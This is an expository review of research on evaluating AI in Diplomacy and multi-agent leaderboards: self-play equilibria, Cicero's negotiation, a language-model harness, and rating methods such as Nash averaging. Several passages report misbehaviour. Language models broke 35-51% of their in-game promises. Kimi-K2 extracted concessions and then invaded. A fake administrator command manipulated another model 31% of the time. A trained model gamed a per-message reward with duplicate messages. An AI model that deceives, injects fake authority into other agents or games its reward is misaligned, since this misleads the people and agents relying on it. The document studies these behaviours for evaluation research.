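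The experiment wasn't perfectly controlled, because seven-player games last four to five times as long and the researchers saved computation by using smaller networks and a less thorough search for candidates. Less effective training could help explain why DORA did poorly among SearchBots, but it can't explain how two separately trained versions of DORA did against each other. After a second training run from a different random start, a single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% with the runs reversed. If one run had produced a better player, that player should have scored above 14.3% against six copies of the weaker one.

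### Why good strategies can be incompatible

Bakhtin and colleagues explain these results by the way support works. Suppose players A and B want to drive a third player's unit out of a province, and each has one unit next to it. They need to agree on who attacks:

| | B attacks | B supports A |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | Neither gets in | A takes the province |
| **A supports B** | B takes the province | Nothing happens |

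In one equilibrium, A attacks with B's support, and in another, B attacks with A's. This is the same coordination problem as in Nash's matching game. Players who have always played together will have settled on one convention, and a newcomer used to the other will fail to coordinate with them. If a game contained ten such choices, there would be 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of conventions, and two independently trained groups would agree on only five choices on average.

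*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) identifies a class of multiplayer games where training by self-play still gives some protection against unfamiliar opponents. In these games, each player's payoff must be, at least approximately, the sum of their payoffs from separate two-player contests. Any near-equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in each contest.

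Diplomacy can't be split exactly into scores between pairs of players. In the Burgundy example, France fails only if Germany contests the province and Italy also cuts the support, so adding a France–Germany score to a France–Italy score can't always give the right result.

Much simpler games show the same problem. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several self-play methods in two symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, and none could reliably secure an equal share in the worst case. In one of the games, the starting strategies could determine which equilibrium training reached. An evaluator who trains many agents separately to use as opponents can still end up with a pool that is less varied than its size suggests. *ConventionPlay* (2026) found, in a small game with several conventions, that most agents trained by self-play learned the ones that were easiest to discover.

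### SearchBot among people and among its own copies

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which starts from a network trained to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. On each turn, SearchBot computes an approximate equilibrium among the players' most likely orders, assuming that everyone will play like the network afterwards.

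SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The site's Elo-like system ranked it 17th of 901 players. Its score depends partly on how draws are counted. The human hosts chose draw-size scoring for most of the games, but the developers had trained SearchBot for sum-of-squares scoring, under which it would have scored 30.9%.

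Gray and colleagues also wanted to know what would happen if people adapted to the program. They measured exploitability as the average, rather than the largest, amount a player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. If one program fills all seven seats, its exploitability is the average score of a best response against six copies of it, minus 14.3 points.

SearchBot needed at least a minute per turn, which made it too slow to train an exploiter against. Gray and colleagues instead trained an exploiter against a fast imitation of SearchBot. It scored at least 42% against six copies of the imitation, about 28 percentage points above an equal share. Against the original imitation network, an exploiter scored at least 54%. Gray and colleagues expect SearchBot itself to be much less exploitable than its imitation. The 42% is a lower bound for the imitation, but it doesn't strictly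 bound SearchBot's exploitability in either direction.

The two top finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention then tried to beat the programs. In 35 games against six copies of each, their average scores were 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot. Gray and colleagues concluded that expert humans could not exploit SearchBot.

Anthony and colleagues give a reason to be careful when interpreting low exploitability. Suppose all seven players follow a fixed script that ends in an equal draw, and all attack anyone who departs from it. Nobody gains by departing, so measured exploitability is low, yet the players may have learned nothing else about the game. If one of them played with six people, nobody else would be following the script.

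A milder effect may have helped SearchBot. Gray and colleagues found that separate runs of its search lead to compatible plans, so six copies may cooperate better with one another than with a person. The experts' 5.7% therefore reflects both how well SearchBot plays and how well its copies cooperate. Its 26.6% on the website isn't affected, because it played there without copies of itself.

A program that is hard to beat when it fills six of the seven seats can still do poorly when one copy plays against six copies of another program. No program in the table scored more than 3.2% against six DORAs, but a single DORA scored less than an equal share against six SearchBots.

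Anthony and colleagues had also tested their training method on Colonel Blotto, a small game where they could compute the distance from equilibrium exactly. Each player secretly divides a number of coins among several fields, and whoever wins the most fields wins the game. With ten coins and three fields, there are 66 possible divisions. Repeatedly training an exact best response to the latest strategy made no progress, because every division loses to some other one. For example, 4, 3, 3 loses to 5, 4, 1. Choosing the best of a few randomly sampled responses worked far better, including in games with three to five players.

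The sampled version of the training method also worked in Diplomacy, where nearly every saved version of the program beat all the earlier ones. The exact measurement used in Blotto did not carry over, so researchers could only look for exploiters, the strongest of which won 48% of games against six copies of the program. Blotto also gives players little opportunity to target one opponent, so it couldn't have revealed problems with alliances.

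### People as the yardstick

When a game has several equilibria, a program that will play with people can aim for strategies that work with human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare the problem of reaching a compatible equilibrium to learning a language. An agent that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long it trained.

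Starting from human games isn't enough, because self-play drifts away from them. The human-started agent's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. The 2022 method therefore adds a penalty for leaving human play throughout training. With $\pi$ for the players' strategies, $u_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s average score and $\tau$ for a network's estimate of how people play, each player maximises

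$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the player copies people exactly and grows as the two strategies move apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the other players' strategies are fixed and action $a$ has expected score $Q(a)$, the best choice is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

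Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, but B would score 2 percentage points more. The player then chooses B 12% of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45% with $\lambda = 0.01$, and practically always with $\lambda = 0.0001$. The resulting program, Diplodocus, models the other players with various values of $\lambda$ and usually plays with a very low one itself. It can therefore look for the best reply to fairly human behaviour.

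Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs: two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which was trained to play as well as possible against an imitation of human play. Each program played 50 games in a tournament with 62 people. Every game had one program and six people, who knew a program was present but not which player it was. The organisers paid the people by the hour to discourage collusion. The Elo ranks below cover the 43 players with at least five games, and the last column comes from separate games against a mixed pool of programs. The ± figures are one standard error.

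| Player | Score with people | Elo rank | Score in the program pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% ± 1 |
| Highest-rated person | 25% ± 6 | 2 | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% ± 1 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% ± 1 |

An agent trained with DORA's method had beaten the best people in the two-player game, but DORA was about average when it played with six people. Results in the pool of programs predicted the coarse ranking well, with both versions of Diplodocus ahead of BRBot and BRBot ahead of DORA. They predicted the gaps less well, since BRBot was about ten points behind Diplodocus in the pool and only three or four behind with people. SearchBot had scored 26.6% on the website but scored 7% in the pool, so a score against one group of opponents can be a poor estimate of the score against another.

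Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly distinguish it from BRBot. With 50 games each, the difference between two programs' scores has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Each program would need about 400 games for a true gap of four points to equal two standard errors. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

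Three expert players provided some independent support. They reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which, and all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with. Diplodocus stayed close to human conventions but did more than imitate human play. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Zijlstra, who had played Austria against it, recalls that it moved into an Austrian home centre early in the game, which players would often take as an act of war. It still ended that game in a very strong position.

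A similar penalty matters much less in two-player zero-sum games. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) used it in small games with known equilibria to choose which equilibrium self-play would reach. The choice changed the result against a perfect opponent by at most 0.0001, and it mattered only against fixed, imperfect opponents. In seven-player Diplomacy, the choice of equilibrium can decide whether a program does well at all, and good play depends partly on the people in the tournament. The same programs might rank differently in a group with other conventions.

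### DipLLM and a fixed pool of programs

Games with people are slow and expensive, so later work has often gone back to testing programs against one another. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model to no-press Diplomacy. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given, which avoids choosing among all combinations at once. They trained it on games that DipNet had played, weighted by the results of a search that stayed close to DipNet's human-like style.

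The evaluation used a pool of five programs, and each game had one copy of one program playing against six copies of another. All played without search to save time. DipLLM scored 23.0%, and Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with negotiation, scored 20.8%. DNVI, another program that started from human data, scored 6.6%, DORA 5.7% and DipNet 1.8%. In further games, DipLLM also won more than an equal share against six copies of Cicero that did use search.

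The standard errors are at most 0.3 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain DipLLM's lead over Cicero. But they do not account for the choice of opponents. DORA is the only one of the five programs trained without any human play, so the pool favours programs that share human conventions. In the table of one-against-six games, every program did badly among DORAs. A pool with more opponents trained without human play could change the scores considerably, and perhaps the order. Even within this pool, DNVI is ahead of DORA on sum-of-squares score but slightly behind it on games won outright.

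Xu and colleagues prove that their training target leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They write that such theoretical insights generalise well to games with more players, citing the DORA and Diplodocus papers. DORA is closer to a counterexample, because its method also had a two-player proof, but its seven-player strategies failed even against those from a second run of the same method. Diplodocus did well after its developers added human data, not because the two-player guarantee extended to seven players.

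General chatbots have also begun to play no-press Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested o3 and Kimi-K2 as France against a fixed set of opponents, all copies of the small language model Devstral-Small. This test compares the chatbots with each other but doesn't show how either would do against experienced players. That question is also open for DipLLM, which Xu and colleagues did not test against people or Diplodocus.

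## Full-press Diplomacy: scoring players who also negotiate

In full-press Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before each turn, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. Messages can ease the coordination problem that hurt DORA, because two players can agree on who attacks and who supports. But messages make scores harder to interpret. A player can gain a centre by making better moves, persuading a neighbour to help, or telling a lie that someone believes, and the final count is the same in each case.

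### Cicero against people

Meta's Cicero was the first program to play the full game at a human level. Its planning module, similar to the one in Diplodocus, predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far. It then chooses a set of orders for Cicero and a desired set for its partner. A language model trained on human games turns these plans into messages, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

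*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports 40 games that the program Cicero played in an anonymous online league, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Nobody told its 82 human opponents that they were playing a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which put it in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

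Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that this was more than double the opponents' average of 12.4%. That comparison exaggerates the lead, because a player who averages 25.8% leaves the other six an average of only (100 − 25.8)/6 = 12.4%. The equal share of 14.3% is a better reference point.

Programs without messages had scored about as well against people in no-press games, with 26.6% for SearchBot and 27% for the better version of Diplodocus. Cicero's score therefore doesn't show that its messages helped, though the comparison doesn't show that they were useless either, because the opponents and some of the scoring rules were different.

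### Separating the messages from the moves

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much Cicero's messages contributed. They restricted its messages in games against itself and measured how often its messages changed what people did.

The first experiment had 180 games, each with seven copies of Cicero. Three randomly chosen copies could send messages, and the other four played in silence. In 60 games the three wrote normally, in another 60 only messages about game actions got through, and in the last 60 the program sent random messages from old human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues estimated how much the messages and the assigned power affected the number of centres. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of message added only 0.2 centres compared with random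 messages (−0.5 to 0.9).

Meaningful messages therefore added little when Cicero played with its own copies. They might matter more among people, because copies of one program share expectations and may coordinate without messages, as SearchBot's copies seemed to do. Each talking copy also had at most two others to talk to, which may have limited the benefit.

For the second experiment, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people each and let Cicero fill the remaining seats. People entered their planned orders before each round of negotiation, and the researchers recorded Cicero's internal plans. Software then translated the messages into orders. If player $i$ suggested an action $a$ to player $j$, it counted as successful persuasion when

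$$a \in \text{final orders of } j \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin \text{initial plan of } j.$$

Suppose Germany plans to move a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden. Under this measure, England has persuaded Germany, though Germany may have changed its mind for another reason. That limitation applies to both human players and Cicero.

Human players and Cicero each tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. When the target was a person, human players succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts and Cicero in 10.9%. Human players also seemed to break their commitments more often, in 1.5% of their messages to other people, compared with 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people. The difference in broken commitments is less reliable, because only about half of the ones the software flagged were real.

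Cicero's messages may also have failed partly because people distrusted programs. The players knew that at least one program was in the game and became fairly good at spotting it. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of people's messages. The same messages might have worked better in the 2022 league, where players had no such warning.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. It also finished with more centres on average than people did with every power:

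| Power | Cicero's average centres at the end | People's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

Cicero was about half as persuasive as people but finished ahead of them, which is good evidence that it wins mainly through its moves. Part of its strategic strength may still come from negotiation, because it uses other players' messages to predict their orders, and a measure of persuasion covers only the messages it sends.

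### A harness for ordinary language models

Cicero needed special training on games played by people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (August 2025; AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) describes a *harness*, software that lets ordinary language models play without such training. The harness describes the board in text, including nearby enemies and each unit's legal moves. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates its relationship with every other power.

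The tested model always plays France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Each tested model plays 20 games, which stop after the game year 1925. Players have three rounds of negotiation before they submit their moves. Fixing the power and the opponents reduces the variation between games, so fewer games are needed. Testing a model cost between $15 and $250.

But the choice of power may affect how far apart the players finish. In the games with Cicero, Cicero and people differed on average by 1.0 centre when playing France and by 6.9 when playing Austria. These averages come from few games (people played France 14 times and England five), but they suggest that a ranking based on France may not hold for the other powers.

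The harness gives each game a score of

$$Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + W\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}}).$$

$Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year of elimination, or the final year if the model survives. $SC$ is its number of supply centres at that point. $W$ is 1 if the model wins and 0 otherwise, so the last term rewards early wins. Years count from 1900. A model that wins with 18 centres in 1919 would score 25 + 18 + (25 − 19) = 49. If it survived to 1925 with ten centres but didn't win, it would score 35.

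Survival alone is worth 25 points, and a survivor with a seventh of the 34 centres would score about 30. The average scores of twelve models ranged from 29.4 for Gemma 3 12B to 41.2 for o3. The formula has no term for negotiation, so messages raise a model's score only if they help it survive or gain centres.

### What the harness score measures

*Democratizing Diplomacy* supports the score with its correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. With twelve models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.89. Most of the correlation comes from four models (o3, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini), and among the other eight it is close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but comes sixth in Diplomacy.

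Even a much higher correlation with Arena ratings wouldn't show that the score measures negotiation. Stronger models are probably better at following the rules, planning moves and writing persuasive messages, so a purely tactical test could correlate just as well. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the correlation is evidence of convergent validity with general ability. A claim about negotiation would also need discriminant evidence, for example that some models do better than their tactical skill predicts when they can exchange messages.

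There are clear signs that the score also depends on skills other than negotiation. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, so a model could negotiate a good deal and then fail to carry it out. Many models also held their units in place far too often. The developers wrote increasingly forceful instructions to attack, ending with a warning that holding meant a 0% win rate. These instructions were mostly about moves. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% before the first version of the instructions to 24.1% with the last. Devstral-Small, playing France, went from three wins in ten games to nine in ten, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

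The most direct test compared o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without messages. o3 led by 3.1 points without messages (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 with them (p = 0.79). The developers suggest that o3's good relationships with its allies made it less likely to take their centres.

The results don't establish that messages changed the lead at all. The relevant figure is the change in the lead,

$$0.65 - 3.1 = -2.45.$$

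The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the lead without messages and 2.4 for the lead with them. The change in the lead therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 2.4^2} \approx 2.7$, which is larger than the change itself. With about 100 games per model in each condition, instead of 20, a change of this size would equal two standard errors. At the reported prices, o3's 100 games with messages would by themselves cost about $1,250.

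Other data from the same games measure diplomacy more directly. The other powers rated o3 much more favourably than Kimi-K2, even allowing for the size of each model's army. The two models had almost the same score with messages, so the score did not reflect a large difference in how they got on with other players.

The developers also used GPT-4o to check whether models kept their promises. On average, models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. They broke promises of support most often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Some of these may be mistakes, because models often get support orders wrong and the check counts a failure to provide promised support as a broken promise. The developers tested the check's reliability by comparing three GPT-4o judges that differed only in their randomness setting. The judges' agreement was moderate, and copies of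 one model can share the same errors.

### Replaying one position

Full games use many tokens and their results vary a lot, so the developers also use *Critical State Analysis*. They save a position from a game, change one thing, such as the instructions, and replay a single phase 30 to 120 times. Each replay uses about 1/80 of the tokens of a full game played to the in-game year 1930, so 120 replays use about as many as one and a half full games.

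If a tactic works half the time, running 120 trials instead of 20 cuts the margin of error on its measured success rate from about 22 percentage points to about 9. Because all trials start from the same position, differences in earlier play add no noise.

In one experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy in 1920, and Turkey had one phase to change their minds. Three models took turns as Turkey and tried six approaches, each in 20 replays, while Mistral-Small played the other powers. Any improvement in a power's rating of Turkey counted as a success. Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little effect. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time.

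The fake command shows that a model can influence others without negotiating skill. It exploits a weakness in how Mistral-Small handles instructions, and a person would probably ignore it. In a full game against similar opponents, any centres Turkey gained this way would count as much as those gained through an honest alliance.

Critical State Analysis also can't show whether a better result in one phase leads to a better game. The persuasion experiment recorded ratings but not whether the other powers later stopped attacking Turkey. A player whose lie works in 1920 may lose an ally over it in 1922, after the replay has ended. In another experiment, Devstral-Small gave more successful orders when the developers removed the history of earlier orders from its instructions. Over a whole game, a player might need that history to remember who had broken a promise.

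More replays don't help with this, and they don't show how a tactic works in other positions. Even 120 replays of one position reduce the uncertainty about that position only. An evaluator would need many different positions, and some full games to check that success in the replays correlates with holding more centres at the end.

### Changing the instructions, opponents and game

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same harness to train Qwen3-235B. They identified patterns in its behaviour during training, then added ten of them to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. The untrained model's average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. This 5.45-point gain is larger than the 3.1-point gap between first and sixth place in the harness results.

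The evidence for the gain is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. Yan and colleagues describe ten games with each set of instructions, but their test statistic, 2.91, matches the reported averages and standard deviations only if there were 20 games with each. With ten, the statistic would be about 2.06 and p about 0.06.

Their training run also shows a risk of rewarding communication itself. The model received 1 point for each centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases, and it learned to send duplicate messages. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, though these earned no points.

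Neither prompt experiment re-ranked a group of models under the new instructions. The order could change, because the harness developers found that smaller models responded especially strongly to better instructions. Rankings under minimal instructions may therefore partly reflect which models most need better instructions.

Some evidence suggests that models rank in roughly the same order on different tests. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists results for 15 models, led by Gemini 3 Pro with 60%. Five of them also appear in the harness results, in the same order except that Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. But CodeSOTA doesn't explain what the percentages mean or who the opponents were, so the two tests may have a lot in common.

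Stronger opponents may reduce the differences between models' scores. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the opponent was GPT-5.4, and a trained agent performed about as well as both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, which suggests that those two models performed similarly. On CodeSOTA's list, however, Gemini 3 Pro is 19 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B. The Gemini versions differ, and the scoring probably does too, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the choice of opponents matters.

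Two games from the harness show how a model's negotiating can change with its opponents. As France, Kimi-K2 threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small, got the concessions it wanted and invaded anyway. As Turkey, it gave in to demands from a Russia played by o3, although it could have defended itself, and was eliminated by 1905. Kimi-K2 also had a different power and position in the second game, so the opponent may not be the only reason for the change. A test with six weak opponents would still not show how a model negotiates with stronger ones. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a public version launched in June 2025, puts seven different models in each game, which tests them against stronger rivals but makes a model's result depend on who else is playing.

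*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that most evaluations of language models in Diplomacy focus on final results. One alternative is to make the moves easier, so that negotiation accounts for more of the result. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, with a four-player game based on Risk that has only 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions. Players negotiate in private and can send troops to help an opponent.

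A mixed group of language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.2% of games under ordinary conditions. When O'Neill and colleagues excluded the tested player from all negotiations, its win rate fell to 12.3%. The opponents could still negotiate with one another, so this drop measures the effect of being left out rather than negotiating skill. Changes to the instructions are more informative about skill. Telling the tested player to bargain harder raised its win rate to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%.

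These results show that negotiation matters, but a win rate doesn't measure how a player negotiates. In 82 games against language models, people won 41.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions. But Gemini made about one promise of troops for every two deals, while people made about one for every sixteen.

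## Ranking players when no best play is known

A player's Diplomacy score depends on who fills the other six seats, and nobody knows which opponents are the right ones. Public leaderboards that rank dozens or hundreds of models have the same problem. Some average results over whatever opponents and tasks are in the data, while others use game theory or voting theory to decide how much each should count.

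### Two leaderboards without an answer key

LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by people's votes. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, so a language model's score depends on how often people prefer its answers and which models it faced. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. The calculation also reweights the votes to correct for some models appearing more often than others.

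Game Arena, which also ran the poker matches, ranks models by the results of games instead of people's opinions. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced it in August 2025, with chess as the first game and over a hundred matches between every pair of models. In February 2026 it added Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves eliminate someone every night, and every day the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote someone out. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier benchmark, had two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a doctor who can protect a player at night, and a seer who can check a player's role.

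It isn't obvious how to turn Werewolf results into a ranking. In an eight-player game, all six players on the villagers' side share a win, regardless of who did the persuading, and a model may play one side much better than the other. The leaderboard Kelly presented, dated 22 January 2026, gives each model an "equilibrium rating", with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two. Kelly doesn't give the formula. Google DeepMind researchers have published several ratings that score players against an equilibrium mix of opponents or tasks instead of an average mix, and the Werewolf rating presumably works similarly.

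### What a copy does to an average

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, explain the problem with averages using three players. In a simplified version of their example, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each player wins half its games. Now add an exact copy of C, which ties with C:

| Player | Average score, three players | Average score with the copy | Score against the equilibrium mix, with or without the copy |
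|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of C | – | 50% | 50% |

B now looks twice as good as A because it beats two opponents while A loses to two, although no player's skill has changed. Elo ratings fitted to these results would put B about 180 points above A and predict that B beats A 74% of the time, even though A always beats B.

The last column uses opponents in proportions that no player can beat on average. Without the copy, each player makes up a third of this mix. With it, A and B still have a third each, while C and its copy share the remaining third. B then loses to A, ties with itself and beats both versions of C, for an average of

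$$\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1 = 50\%.$$

Adding copies of a player can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three players predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, because the close games involving B outweigh the lopsided ones between A and C.

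Near-copies can end up on a real leaderboard unintentionally, since developers often release several similar versions of a model. Reweighting votes by how often each model appears doesn't solve this, because ten similar models still count as ten opponents.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues call their solution *Nash averaging*. Imagine a game in which two people each choose one player from the leaderboard, and the payoff is the log-odds that the first choice beats the second. This imaginary game is always two-player and zero-sum, so a computer can easily find an equilibrium. If $m_j$ is player $j$'s share of the equilibrium mix and $P_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ beats $j$, then

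$$\text{rating}_i = \sum_j m_j \log \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}}.$$

Different equilibria can give different ratings to players outside the mix, so the method uses the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly. If one player beats all the others, that player makes up the whole mix, and everyone else's rating depends on their results against that player. If the results form a perfect cycle, every player gets a rating of zero.

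This gives one damaging opponent much more weight than an ordinary average does. If the adversary that beats KataGo were on the list, the mix would include the adversary, KataGo and the players who beat the adversary, and all of them would tie.

Small changes in the results can also cause large changes in the ratings. Suppose X beats Y 82% of the time, Y beats Z 82% of the time, and X and Z are almost even. If Z wins 50.1% of its games against X, the three form a cycle and all get a rating of zero. If X wins 50.1% instead, X alone makes up the mix and Y's rating drops to −1.5, which means an 18% chance of winning against X. It would take about a million games between X and Z to tell these cases apart.

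A less drastic change is to keep Elo and give each player two extra numbers to represent cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. The extended version picked all three correctly, and its predicted win rates were within six percentage points of the actual results. It predicts individual matches better than Elo, but adding copies of a player can still distort its ratings.

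Nash averaging can also rate players on tasks. One side of the imaginary game then chooses players, and the other chooses the tasks on which they do worst. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that human players tied for first place with the best programs. They suggest that earlier claims of better-than-human performance arose because the test set included too many games that suit programs.

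Lanctot and colleagues are less convinced. The method is meant to use all the data, but in their analysis of eight Atari programs, the equilibrium used only four of the 54 games. When they added human players and a program that acts at random, the equilibrium used a different set of four, with only Breakout in both sets. The human players joined the tie for first place, and one of the four programs previously in the tie dropped out.

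### A game between a prompt, a king and a rebel

A leaderboard like LMArena compares two models on a prompt, so the imaginary game needs three players, one for the prompt and one for each model. Nash averaging is hard to extend beyond two-player zero-sum games because equilibria become difficult to compute and to choose between (*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, 2022).

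Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a game with these three players:

- The *king* chooses a model and earns between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers its answer to the rebel's.
- The *rebel* chooses a model to beat the king's and earns the opposite amount. If it chooses the same model as the king, it gets −1.
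- The *prompt player* chooses the prompt and earns more the further apart the two answers are, whichever one wins.

A model's rating is how much the king would gain by switching to that model while the other two players keep their equilibrium strategies. No player gains by leaving an equilibrium, so the best models score zero and the others score less.

An extra copy of a prompt gives the prompt player no new option. The copies can share the original's weight, leaving the king and rebel in the same situation as before. But this game isn't zero-sum, and it has many equilibria that produce different ratings. Liu and colleagues found 80 equilibria without randomisation and computed another 128 with it. Copies can still change the ratings if they affect which equilibrium the method selects.

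The method begins with nearly random choices and gradually makes the players more sensitive to their payoffs. At each stage, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$x_i(a) \propto t_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\tau},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the action's expected payoff, $t_i(a)$ is its starting probability, and $\tau$ falls slowly towards zero. This is the same formula that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy, except that $t_i$ now describes a neutral starting point instead of human habits. The standard neutral choice gives every action the same probability. If there is one prompt A and three copies of prompt B, B starts with 75%, which can lead to a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues therefore measure how similar the actions' payoffs are and treat copies as one action, so A and B start with 50% each.

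They also simulated developers building models to climb the leaderboard. Each model has several separate skills, each prompt tests some mixture of them, and every new model has to take first place. With Elo ratings, the models improved mainly at the skills that were most common in the prompts. If 70% of the testing is on coding and 30% on writing, a point of coding skill adds 0.7 to the average score and a point of writing skill adds 0.3. Adding prompts chosen because they separated the models well made the specialisation worse. With equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving across skills. The simulation assumes that developers care only about rank, so it shows an incentive but not how strongly real developers respond to it.

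Liu and colleagues ran a test on real data with 500 prompts and 17 models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. At first, the equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. Then they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first by equilibrium rating after 500 copies. When the added prompts were only near-copies, the ratings changed gradually.

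Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model. Liu and colleagues warn that it may favour its own answers and that their ranking isn't an objective assessment. An equilibrium rating doesn't correct this kind of bias, because it takes the judge's preferences as given. It also requires many judgments, because every pair of models has to answer every prompt. With eight judgments per comparison, this small test took 544,000.

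Whether to ignore copied prompts depends on why they are there. If someone floods the site with one question to hurt a rival, the copies should not count. But if thousands of people independently ask for help with the same task, the repetition shows what users need, and a plain average would better predict how satisfied they'll be.

### Treating tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues want evaluators to keep control over how much each task counts. They treat every task as a voter that ranks the players, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Three properties matter most:

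- *Condorcet consistency*: a player that beats every other player in a majority of tasks comes first.
- *Population consistency*: if two separate sets of tasks have the same winner, that player also wins when the sets are combined.
- *Clone consistency*: adding near-copies of a player doesn't change the ranking.

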